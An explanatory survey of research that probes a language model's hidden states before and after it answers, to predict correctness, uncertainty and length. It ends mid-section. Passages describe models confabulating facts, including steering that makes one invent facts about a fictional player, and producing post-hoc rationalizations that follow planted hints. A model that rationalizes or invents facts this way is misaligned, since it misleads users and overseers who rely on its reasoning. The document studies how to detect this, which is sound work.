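# Comparing a language model's internal state before and after it answers

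## Which internal states are compared, and how they are read

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these numbers, and researchers use them to predict things about the model's answer, especially whether it is correct. Some researchers record the numbers before the model starts answering, some record them after it finishes, and some compare the two. The comparison might reveal faults that readers can't see in the finished text, such as an invented fact or an argument that the model composed for a conclusion it had already reached.

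Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used both viewpoints in an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they could answer it, called P(IK) for "I know". They also showed models an answer and asked for P(True), the probability that the answer was correct.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to it. A layer's output is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream, and much later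 work uses the paper's description of the stack. The *hidden state* is the value of the sum at one token position after one layer. A model with 32 layers produces 1,600 hidden states for a prompt of 50 tokens, and in a model of that depth each state commonly holds 4,096 numbers.

The additions come from feed-forward networks, which transform the vector at each position separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. For attention, the model also computes a query, a key and a value vector at each token. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as the information sought at that token, the key as the information available there, and the value as the content itself. The model compares the current token's query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights.

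In the models that matter here, attention runs in one direction. A mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, so that position t draws only on positions 1 to t. Researchers call this causal attention. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, write out the whole step. In slightly simpler notation, layer ℓ does this at position t:

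a = h_t(ℓ−1) + Attention(h_1(ℓ−1), …, h_t(ℓ−1))

h_t(ℓ) = a + FeedForward(a)

After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Why the earlier state does not change

Suppose a prompt ends at position 10 and the answer starts at position 11. The vector that enters the first layer at position 10 depends only on token 10 and its place in the text. Each layer then adds a quantity that depends only on positions 1 to 10, so nothing at position 11 or later affects the result. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that programs that run language models store the keys and values of past tokens and reuse them at each step. This reuse would fail if later tokens could change those keys and values.

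"Before" and "after" refer to two positions in the text, each with its own hidden state. If a model's state shifted while it answered, the state at the later position differs from the state at the earlier one. Part of that difference is trivial, because the two positions usually hold different tokens. A *difference score* is any number or vector that combines the two readings, for example by subtracting one from the other. It includes the trivial part unless the researcher removes it.

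Causal attention also limits what an early reading can predict. If a model is asked the same question ten times and chooses its words partly at random, its state at the end of the prompt will be the same in all ten runs, though some answers may be right and others wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, raise this as an objection to readings that use the prompt alone. Such a reading can at most predict the share of runs that will succeed. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, therefore estimate a success rate for each question, from 50 runs with small models and 5 with a larger one. They also use single right-or-wrong labels, for instance under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token. In that case the prompt determines the answer, although the model may still need many more steps of computation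 to reach it.

### The positions on one question

Orgad and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?", to which a model replies that the capital is Hartford, an iconic city, and so on. Studies repeatedly examine three positions in such an exchange.

| Position | Token in the example | What the hidden state can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token (*pre-answer state*) | The final token before the reply starts | The whole question, no word of the reply |
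| Exact answer token | "Hartford" | The question and the reply up to and including "Hartford" |
| Last answer token, or the one just after it (*post-answer state*) | The closing full stop, or the marker that ends the reply | The question and the complete reply |

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) popularized the outer two positions under the abbreviations TBG (token before generating) and SLT (second last token). The middle position comes from Orgad and colleagues, who define exact answer tokens as those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. They use another language model to identify these tokens.

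The last prompt token is seldom part of the question, because chat models wrap each message in a template. Lugoloobi and colleagues show that the Qwen2.5 template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by a line break, while the DeepSeek-R1 template ends with a tag that opens the model's reasoning. Because attention is causal, only the last position has access to the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that needs the whole prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues try several of the final template tokens and keep whichever predicts best, so "the state before the answer" can mean slightly different positions in different studies.

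It is also easy to be off by one token. The state at the word "is" produces the token "Hartford", and the state at "Hartford" is the first to have the name as an input. A reading at "is" therefore comes before the commitment, even though the reply has begun. When the reply is a single token, such as "Yes", the pre-answer state produces it.

Models that reason in text write a chain of thought before the answer, which adds another position at which to read the state. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) record the state just before the first token of the reasoning (the *pre-reasoning state*) and the state at its last token, before the answer (the *post-reasoning state*). The pre-reasoning state is the same as the pre-answer state in the table, since the model has not yet written any output. They also record states in between, indexed by the fraction of the reasoning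 already written, so that chains of thought of different lengths can be aligned.

### The answer, its correctness and the model's uncertainty

A study may try to read a model's answer, the answer's correctness, or the model's uncertainty from a hidden state. If a model replies "New Haven" to the Connecticut question in ten runs out of ten, the answer is wrong but the model's uncertainty is low. A method that reads one of these properties well may be useless for the others.

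The answer a model is about to give can differ from the one its hidden state best supports. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested yes-or-no questions about invented worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They used a simple classifier to read the state at the last prompt token. On 80 such questions, it recovered the answer supported by the prompt's evidence at least 96.9 percent of the time in each of eight models. The models' own "Yes" or "No", produced from the same position, was right in 35 to 52.5 percent of cases. The set is small and artificial, but the gap is large enough to show that the answer read from a state can differ from the one the model writes.

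The label for whether an answer is correct has to come from outside the model, from a comparison of the answer with a reference. The same answer can get different labels depending on whether the comparison uses exact match, word overlap or sameness of meaning. The *correctness signal* is the information a classifier can extract from a hidden state about whether the answer is or will be right.

Uncertainty has no outside reference to be checked against. Liang and colleagues define it as the spread of the model's predictions, so a model that names Hartford, Bridgeport and New Haven in three runs is uncertain whichever of them is right. They reserve "confidence" for an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct. But 146 of the 159 papers they survey judge their uncertainty scores by how well those scores predict correctness, so a good result in this literature usually shows that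 a score predicts correctness and is only indirect evidence that it measures uncertainty.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes one hidden state and returns a score for one property. The language model stays as it is; only the probe learns. The commonest kind is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their products entry by entry, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect states from thousands of questions, label each one (say, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong) and adjust w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. They train a separate probe for each layer and position. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) finds that the best layer usually lies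 between the middle and the end of the network, but varies with the model and the dataset. Choosing the layer on the test questions would make the probe look more accurate than it is, so careful researchers choose it on other data.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a still simpler method, the difference of means. They average the states for questions that the model got right, average those for questions it got wrong, and subtract:

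w = μ_right − μ_wrong

The score of a new state is its distance along this direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages, or (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For example, suppose states have only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. Then w = (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new state (4, 1) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7, which puts it on the side of the right answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues deliberately chose a simple method because a powerful classifier might compute a property that the model itself had not computed. Success with a single direction suggests that the model already represents the property in a simple form.

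Even a simple probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit accidental patterns in the data. One check is to train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and see how much worse it does. Ding and Zhang require more before they say that a state "encodes" an answer. The probe must also give the opposite answer on a near-identical prompt that reverses cause and effect, and probes with a random direction must fail on both prompts.

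Probing is correlational, as the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it, so it does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Causal claims call for interventions. *Steering* adds a vector to a hidden state, and *patching* replaces the state with one from another run; the researcher then checks whether the output changes. When Ding and Zhang steered one 7-billion-parameter model along the readable direction they had found, its "Yes" or "No" answer did not reliably change. Replacing the whole state at the last prompt token with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers, so the full state evidently affected the output.

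### Scoring a probe

Most studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible right-wrong pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

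Calibration depends on the values of the scores, not their order. If a probe is calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it scores 0.7, for example, are right. Halving all six scores above leaves the AUROC at 0.89 but lowers the average score from 0.52 to 0.26, while half the answers are still right. Scoring every answer 0.5 gives perfect calibration on this set, but all nine pairs tie and the AUROC falls to 0.5. Liang and colleagues make the same point about constant scores, and note that papers often report ranking results as if they were calibration.

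Confusing a probe's AUROC with its calibration is especially harmful when comparing two positions. If one probe scores an answer 0.4 before the model gives it and another scores it 0.7 afterwards, the rise of 0.3 is meaningful only if both probes are calibrated. Even if both have an excellent AUROC, their scales can differ so much that subtracting one score from the other gives only noise.

### Reading both states in one pass

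Researchers can usually read hidden states after the model has finished answering. In *teacher forcing*, they join the prompt and the answer into one text and run the model over it once, without generating anything. Singh (2026) used this method on answers from three models in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, a study of questions in Hindi, English and a mixture of the two. Singh took the state at every layer at both the last prompt token and the last answer token. Because attention is causal, the pre-answer state from this pass is the same as when the model began to write, apart from rounding.

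In Singh's data, a high AUROC can be based on very few correct answers. Mistral-7B, one of the three models, got fewer than 1 percent of 2,242 Hindi questions right, so any AUROC for it on those questions depends on at most 22 correct answers.

Researchers can also feed the model an answer it did not write. For example, they can paste "New Haven" after the Connecticut question and compare the resulting state with the one after "Hartford". The pre-answer state is identical in both cases, so any difference between the two post-answer states must come from the answer. However, the model might never have written the pasted answer itself, so its post-answer state may reflect how improbable the text was rather than whether it was true.

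### What confabulation and rationalization should look like

Researchers have not settled on terms for a model's errors. Orgad and colleagues cite a review that found 31 different frameworks for "hallucination", and they use the word for every kind of mistake. Here, *confabulation* means producing a fluent, specific answer or explanation without the knowledge or process that the text implies. This includes inventing a birth year, even if the year turns out to be right, but not consistently repeating a false fact that the model has learned.

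Before a confabulated answer, the model's internal state should show a weak correctness signal and high uncertainty, since nothing in the model determines the answer. The state afterwards is harder to predict. Once the text contains a definite name, the state might resemble that for a known fact, and the rise in the correctness signal would reveal the confabulation. Alternatively, the state after the answer might also indicate an error, and the signal would stay low.

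In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that makes this hard to settle from first principles. They blocked attention from the key words of the question to everything after them and checked whether a probe's classification of the answer flipped. In some cases it flipped, so the signal had depended on the link between question and answer, while in others it stayed the same, so the signal evidently came from the answer's own text. The second result was more common for obscure people and places, where a model is most likely to make things up, so for those answers the later reading may depend little on whether the answer fits the question. A reading may also rise from low to high simply because the model worked out a correct answer while writing it.

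*Post-hoc rationalization is* written reasoning that justifies an answer the model reached some other way. A probe for the answer should find the same one in the model's internal state before and after the reasoning, because the reasoning makes no difference to it. Easy sums produce this pattern too, since the model has the result at once and the written steps are unnecessary, though not dishonest.

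To identify motivated reasoning, Mirtaheri and Belkin ask a model each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that favors one option. They label the reasoning motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it keeps its own different answer. Motivated and aligned runs both end on the hinted option, so only the run without the hint distinguishes them. Finding the hint in the model's internal state is a poor guide to whether the model followed it. In two of their three models, a probe on the post-reasoning state recovers the hinted option more than 86 percent of the time, and it does well even on runs in which the model rejected the hint.

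## What the state before the answer predicts about success and uncertainty

A probe on a model's internal state before the model writes anything can often predict whether it will answer a factual question correctly. The predictions are less reliable for problems that take several steps of reasoning, and how impressive they look depends heavily on the baseline researchers choose.

### Building and testing a pre-answer probe

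Most studies follow the same procedure:

1. Give the model a question and store its hidden state at the last prompt token, at every layer.
2. Let the model answer, once or many times, and grade each answer against a reference.
3. Turn the grades into a label for the question, such as "right", "wrong" or "wrong in 70 percent of runs".
4. Fit a probe, and choose its layer, on some of the questions.
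5. Test the probe on the remaining questions, then on questions from a different dataset.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows why the fourth step needs care. To keep the probe from fitting accidental patterns, the author compresses each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states vary most. The author computes even this compression from the training questions alone.

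Testing a probe on a second dataset can show whether it is only recognizing the topic. If a model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe can score well on a mixed set of questions just by telling the two subjects apart. On a set that contained only geography, the same probe could not predict which questions the model would get right.

### Transfer from trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets: birth years, the countries of cities, simple sums, Olympic gold medals and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from three families, and asked only questions with free-form answers, since a model can get multiple-choice questions right by luck. They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA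 questions to choose the layer for each model and computed the probe's direction from other TriviaQA questions.

They compared the probe with two alternatives. The first was a classifier that received only an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text, so it had no access to the state of the model that would answer. The second was the answering model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 percent. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

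| Test questions | Probe on the pre-answer state | Classifier on the question's text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

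On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible version built from decision trees beat it for all six. The wording of a trivia question is evidently a good predictor of whether a model will get it right. The evidence for a signal inside the model therefore comes from the next four rows, where the text classifier did much worse and the probe usually still worked well. The two exceptions were Qwen 2.5 7B on medals, where the text classifier did better than the probe, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama on simple sums, where the model's stated confidence was the best predictor of its success.

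The probe's ranking of questions transferred better than its cut-off for predicting success. For Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA direction reached an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions, but with a cut-off chosen on TriviaQA, its accuracy at predicting success or failure on them was only 0.50. A direction and cut-off fitted to the city questions reached an accuracy of 0.77. Anyone who wants yes-or-no predictions on new material probably needs some graded answers from it to set the cut-off.

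The same direction worked well for simple sums, so arithmetic alone does not explain its failure on GSM8K. GSM8K's word problems take several steps, and the models solved only 11 to 44 percent of them in this setup. Training on more TriviaQA questions did not help, but training on GSM8K itself raised prediction accuracy a little, from about 0.50 to between 0.65 and 0.67. The pre-answer state therefore contains some information about success on word problems, in a direction that training on trivia questions does not find.

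Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt demanded an answer in a set format. These replies scored lower than ordinary wrong answers, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had labeled both as wrong. The researchers suggest that the direction measures confidence as well as correctness. Individual cases fit this reading. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

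### Success in mathematics and programming

Probes predict success in mathematics better when researchers train them on mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B for five answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if the most common answer was right. Their probe scored an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.78 on GSM8K. A baseline that used only word frequencies in the question scored 0.76 on MATH and 0.57 on GSM8K. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.72 on GSM8K, far better than any of the trivia probes.

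They also compared two kinds of difficulty, using problems from an American school competition. One set of probes predicted difficulty ratings based on students' results, and another predicted how often the model would succeed. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. So the state before the answer predicts how hard people find a problem better than it predicts how often the model will solve it. The two kinds of difficulty still differ, because the success probe predicted the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, better than the human ratings did. Even so, part of a success probe's score may come from the difficulty of the question.

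Lugoloobi and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B's success becomes harder to predict as its reasoning effort rises. The average AUROC over three mathematics datasets falls from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The AUROC doesn't decline on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems (0.85, 0.84 and 0.86), but it falls from 0.79 to 0.69 on a school competition with 2,975. Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME, a harder competition with only 30 test problems. The model solves nearly all of these at high effort, so one or two failures determine the AUROC, and the school competition is better evidence for a decline. Some decline would make sense, because a model that reasons for longer does more of its work after the pre-answer state.

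Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to decide which of five models, or settings of a model, should receive each problem. For model i, they took the probe's estimate p_i of the chance of success, subtracted a penalty for the expected cost c_i, and picked the model with the highest result:

score_i = p_i − λ·c_i

A larger λ gives more weight to saving money. With λ at 0.2, this method solved 91.7 percent of MATH for $10.35, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort solved 92.0 percent for $40.00, almost four times as much. Running the same model at medium effort would have achieved most of that saving without a probe, since it solved 91.4 percent for $11.78. With perfect knowledge of which models would succeed, the same rule would have solved 95.7 percent for $6.37.

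Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks, and the model's first program passed the tests in 40 percent of cases. A probe on the state before the answer predicted whether that program would pass, with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks into training and test sets. Di Cicco chose the probe's layer separately for each split, using only the training set.

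Longer task descriptions tend to go with particular outcomes, so the probe might have worked by detecting length. A classifier that received only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657. To remove the effect of length from the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of its 2,560 entries:

h_d = a_d + b_d·n + r_d

Here h_d is one entry of the state, n is the number of prompt tokens, and a_d and b_d are constants estimated on the training tasks. The remainder r_d is what is left of the entry after subtracting the linear effect of length. A probe trained on the remainders alone reached 0.842, so length accounts for only a small part of the original result.

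Length is a weak baseline, however. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a word-frequency baseline on the same benchmark, with other models and a different definition of success. It reached 0.86, compared with 0.91 for their probe, and for a DeepSeek model it slightly beat the probe, 0.83 to 0.81. Di Cicco did not test such a baseline or control for the benchmark's easy, medium and hard tiers. Di Cicco's study also cut programs off at 1,024 tokens, so its probe may partly predict which tasks need a long program.

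### One graded answer or an expected error rate

Most of these probes learn from one right-or-wrong label per question. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, argue that a probability is a better target, because the model has not yet chosen an answer. They define the risk for a prompt x as the expected error rate over everything the model might answer:

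p*(x) = Σ_a p(a | x) · 1[a is incorrect]

The sum runs over all possible answers a, p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and the last factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the researchers sample N of them and use the share that are wrong:

ŷ(x) = (number of wrong answers) / N

This estimate is right on average, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no other estimate with that property varies less from sample to sample. They draw ten answers at temperature 1, where the model samples from its own unadjusted probabilities.

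Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut and gives Hartford a probability of 0.3 and seven other cities 0.1 each. Greedy decoding produces Hartford, so the greedy answer is labeled correct, but a user who samples an answer will get a wrong one 70 percent of the time. Ten samples would give an estimated error rate of about 0.7, with a standard error of 0.14. If the model will always run with greedy decoding, however, the label for the greedy answer is the correct target, and the error rate under sampling is misleading.

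In tests on five models of up to 9 billion parameters, the new target helped unevenly. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma-4-E2B but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the AUROC did not change for two of the five models.

Changing the probe often made a bigger difference. Miftakhova and Zaytsev used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each prompt token and takes a weighted average of the tokens' hidden states. For Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD, with ordinary labels, it reached 0.85, compared with 0.70 for a linear probe. But the linear probe used a plain average over the prompt at the last layer, so the comparison does not show how much an attention probe would gain over a good probe on the last prompt token.

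It is still unclear whether success under a fixed decoding rule is easier to predict than a success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that it is, but they score predictions of the first by AUROC and predictions of the second by rank correlation, and these scores are not comparable.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of uncertainty, requires only the model's own answers, whereas an error rate also requires reference answers. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state at two token positions. Researchers still use these positions, as Mrykhin and Malykh did in 2026.

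To compute semantic entropy, Kossen and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same. A second language model decides whether two answers belong together, by checking whether each implies the other, so "Hartford" and "It's Hartford" count as one answer. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Ten answers that all mean Hartford have an entropy of 0. If five mean Hartford, three mean Bridgeport and two mean New Haven, the entropy is 1.03 (using natural logarithms), and if the answers name ten different cities, it is 2.30. A model that always answers New Haven also has an entropy of 0, although it is always wrong.

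Kossen and colleagues divided the questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to tell them apart. With short answers, probes on the post-answer state reached AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, and probes on the pre-answer state did only slightly worse. Some of the highest scores arise because the BioASQ dataset contains many yes-or-no questions. These have few possible answers and therefore low entropy, so a probe can do well by recognizing the type of question.

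In a more demanding check with Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, Kossen and colleagues added a passage from which the model could work out the answer. Accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. They ran this check on the post-answer state, so it supports the pre-answer result only indirectly.

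Kossen and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar datasets, probes trained on semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness did, by 8 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) for three smaller models. They suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a hidden state because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

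### Features for known and unknown names

For questions about particular people or things, part of the early signal may come from the model recognizing the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for this recognition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature is active when it contributes to the sum.

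Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on known entities minus how often it was active on unknown ones. They searched for features that separated the two groups well for all four kinds of entity, and found the best ones in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

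These features affect whether the model refuses to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. It refused much less often when they altered its weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player. These were strong interventions, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

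The features appear at the last token of the name, which usually comes before the last prompt token. In later layers, attention normally carries facts about the entity from the name to the last prompt token. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity feature suppresses this attention, which is a plausible way recognition could affect the pre-answer state.

Such a mechanism would help explain why a probe trained on trivia also works for questions about cities and birth years but not for word problems, where recognizing names doesn't help. But nobody has shown that the trivia probes depend on it. Recognizing a name is also only a rough sign that the model knows the answer, since it may know a player's team but not his birthplace.

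### Length, format and other features of the reply

The pre-answer state also predicts features of the reply unrelated to its correctness. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes to predict the length of a reply, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, and the option the model would choose after an explanation. Other probes predicted whether an answer would be right and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. The probes beat chance on all six tasks for eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset for each task.

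Dong and colleagues call this response planning, and they count any prediction clearly better than chance as evidence for it. That standard is low, because a probe could predict length from the request without any plan in the model. A request for a detailed history, for example, calls for a longer reply than a request for a date. When models were told to estimate the length of their own replies, their estimates were much worse than the probe's, so the information is hard to get by asking. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the information the probes find.

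Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the reply. Their accuracy in predicting the choice of animal and the correctness of answers was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model planning at first, then writing word by word, and finally returning to the plan. But they had trained the probes on prompt states, so accuracy could also have fallen because the same information takes a different form in the middle of a reply.

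Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, made such predictions more reliable by letting the probe abstain. They used a separate set of questions to find the lowest confidence at which the probe was right at least 90 percent of the time. Below that confidence, the probe made no prediction and the model wrote its answer as usual. On a set of harmful and harmless prompts, probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted whether the model would refuse for 83 percent of the prompts, and more than 90 percent of those predictions were right. For questions that might have no answer, the probes made predictions much less often, in 15 percent of cases in one dataset and 44 percent in another. The probes also predicted some failures to follow a required format, and did worse when replies were long.

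Ashok and May's probes performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Dong and colleagues had beaten chance at nearly the same task, on two of the same datasets. They used nonlinear probes and searched over every layer and eleven probe sizes, while Ashok and May used linear probes and mostly a single middle layer. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

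## Whether the early signal comes from the model or from the question

A probe may predict which questions a model will get right by detecting features of the question rather than what the model knows. Some questions are hard for every model, and the state at the end of the prompt contains the question's topic, date and format as well as whatever the model has retrieved from memory. Researchers have tried four ways to separate these sources, and the results differ between factual questions, mathematics and logic.

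### How a topic alone can produce a good score

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and a probe has learned only to tell geography from sport.

| Subject | Right answers | Wrong answers | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Sport | 20 | 80 | 0 |

If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, there is a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that the right one is about geography and the wrong one about sport, and the probe ranks them correctly. There is a 32 percent chance that both are about the same subject, so their scores tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, about as high as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes reached on trivia. Within either subject, the AUROC is 0.5. The probe would do just as well for any other model with the same accuracy on each subject.

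Real datasets contain many such shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) reports that LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions in the trivia dataset Mintaka, but only 40 percent of those that ask for a number. A probe can therefore gain accuracy by recognizing the type of question. Models also tend to give wrong answers to questions about changing facts, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", so a reference to time is another clue. Other shortcuts come from faulty answer keys. The ParaRel dataset asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many such questions have incomplete keys, a probe can learn that answers about fields of work usually count as wrong.

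### Predicting success from the question alone

Seo and colleagues estimate the combined effect of all these shortcuts without having to identify each one. They take an embedding of the question from Sentence-BERT, a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a classifier on it to predict whether LLaMA will answer correctly. The encoder has no access to LLaMA's state and is too small to store many facts, so they assume that it captures little besides the question's topic and form. They call the classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), and subtract it from the score of a probe on LLaMA's own state:

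model's contribution ≈ score of the probe on LLaMA's state − AQE

They also made harder versions of the datasets, for example by testing on topics absent from the training questions. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B. Questions in the Explain dataset ask for a longer account of a person, place or work.

| Test questions | Question alone (AQE) | Probe on LLaMA's state |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 |
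| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain, original | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original ParaRel, the question alone accounts for most of the probe's high score. On new topics both scores fall, but the probe's advantage over the encoder grows from 6 to 13 points, so LLaMA's state contains some information that the encoder lacks. Results for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA on ParaRel are similar. The question alone scores 0.86 and the probe 0.90 on the original questions, compared with 0.53 and 0.69 on new topics. On Explain, the probe's advantage shrinks from 15 points to 7 on new topics, so most of its apparent success with long answers depended on familiar topics.

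The size of the probe's advantage over the encoder also depends on the measure. When Seo and colleagues removed the comparison questions from HotpotQA, the probe beat the encoder by 18 points of AUROC, which measures how well each ranks the questions, but by only 0.3 points of accuracy, which measures their yes-or-no predictions. About 71 percent of the answers were wrong, so a classifier that nearly always predicts failure is already fairly accurate.

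A simpler signal sometimes transferred better than the probe. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the original ParaRel, this average had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for the probe, but on new topics it reached 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the probe. A single number can carry little information about a question's topic, which may be why the average did no worse on new topics.

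Subtracting one score from the other assumes that the question and the model contribute separately. Their contributions often overlap, since a famous name makes a question easier for every model and also makes it likely that this model has learned the answer. A small encoder may also miss signs of difficulty that a larger one would detect, and the subtraction would then overstate the model's contribution. A fairer comparison would use another model of about the same size as the one being tested.

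### Reading another model's state for the same question

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, make that comparison. To predict whether Qwen will answer a question correctly, for example, they give the same question to Llama, record Llama's state at the last token of the question, and train a probe on it with Qwen's results as the labels. They describe a hidden state as having two parts:

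h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part holds features of the question that any model could extract, such as its subject and the people it names. The private part holds whatever is specific to the model and predicts its success, such as whether it retrieved the fact. The symbol ⊕ means that the state contains both. If a probe on Qwen's own state beats the best probe on an outside model's state, the difference is evidence of a private part.

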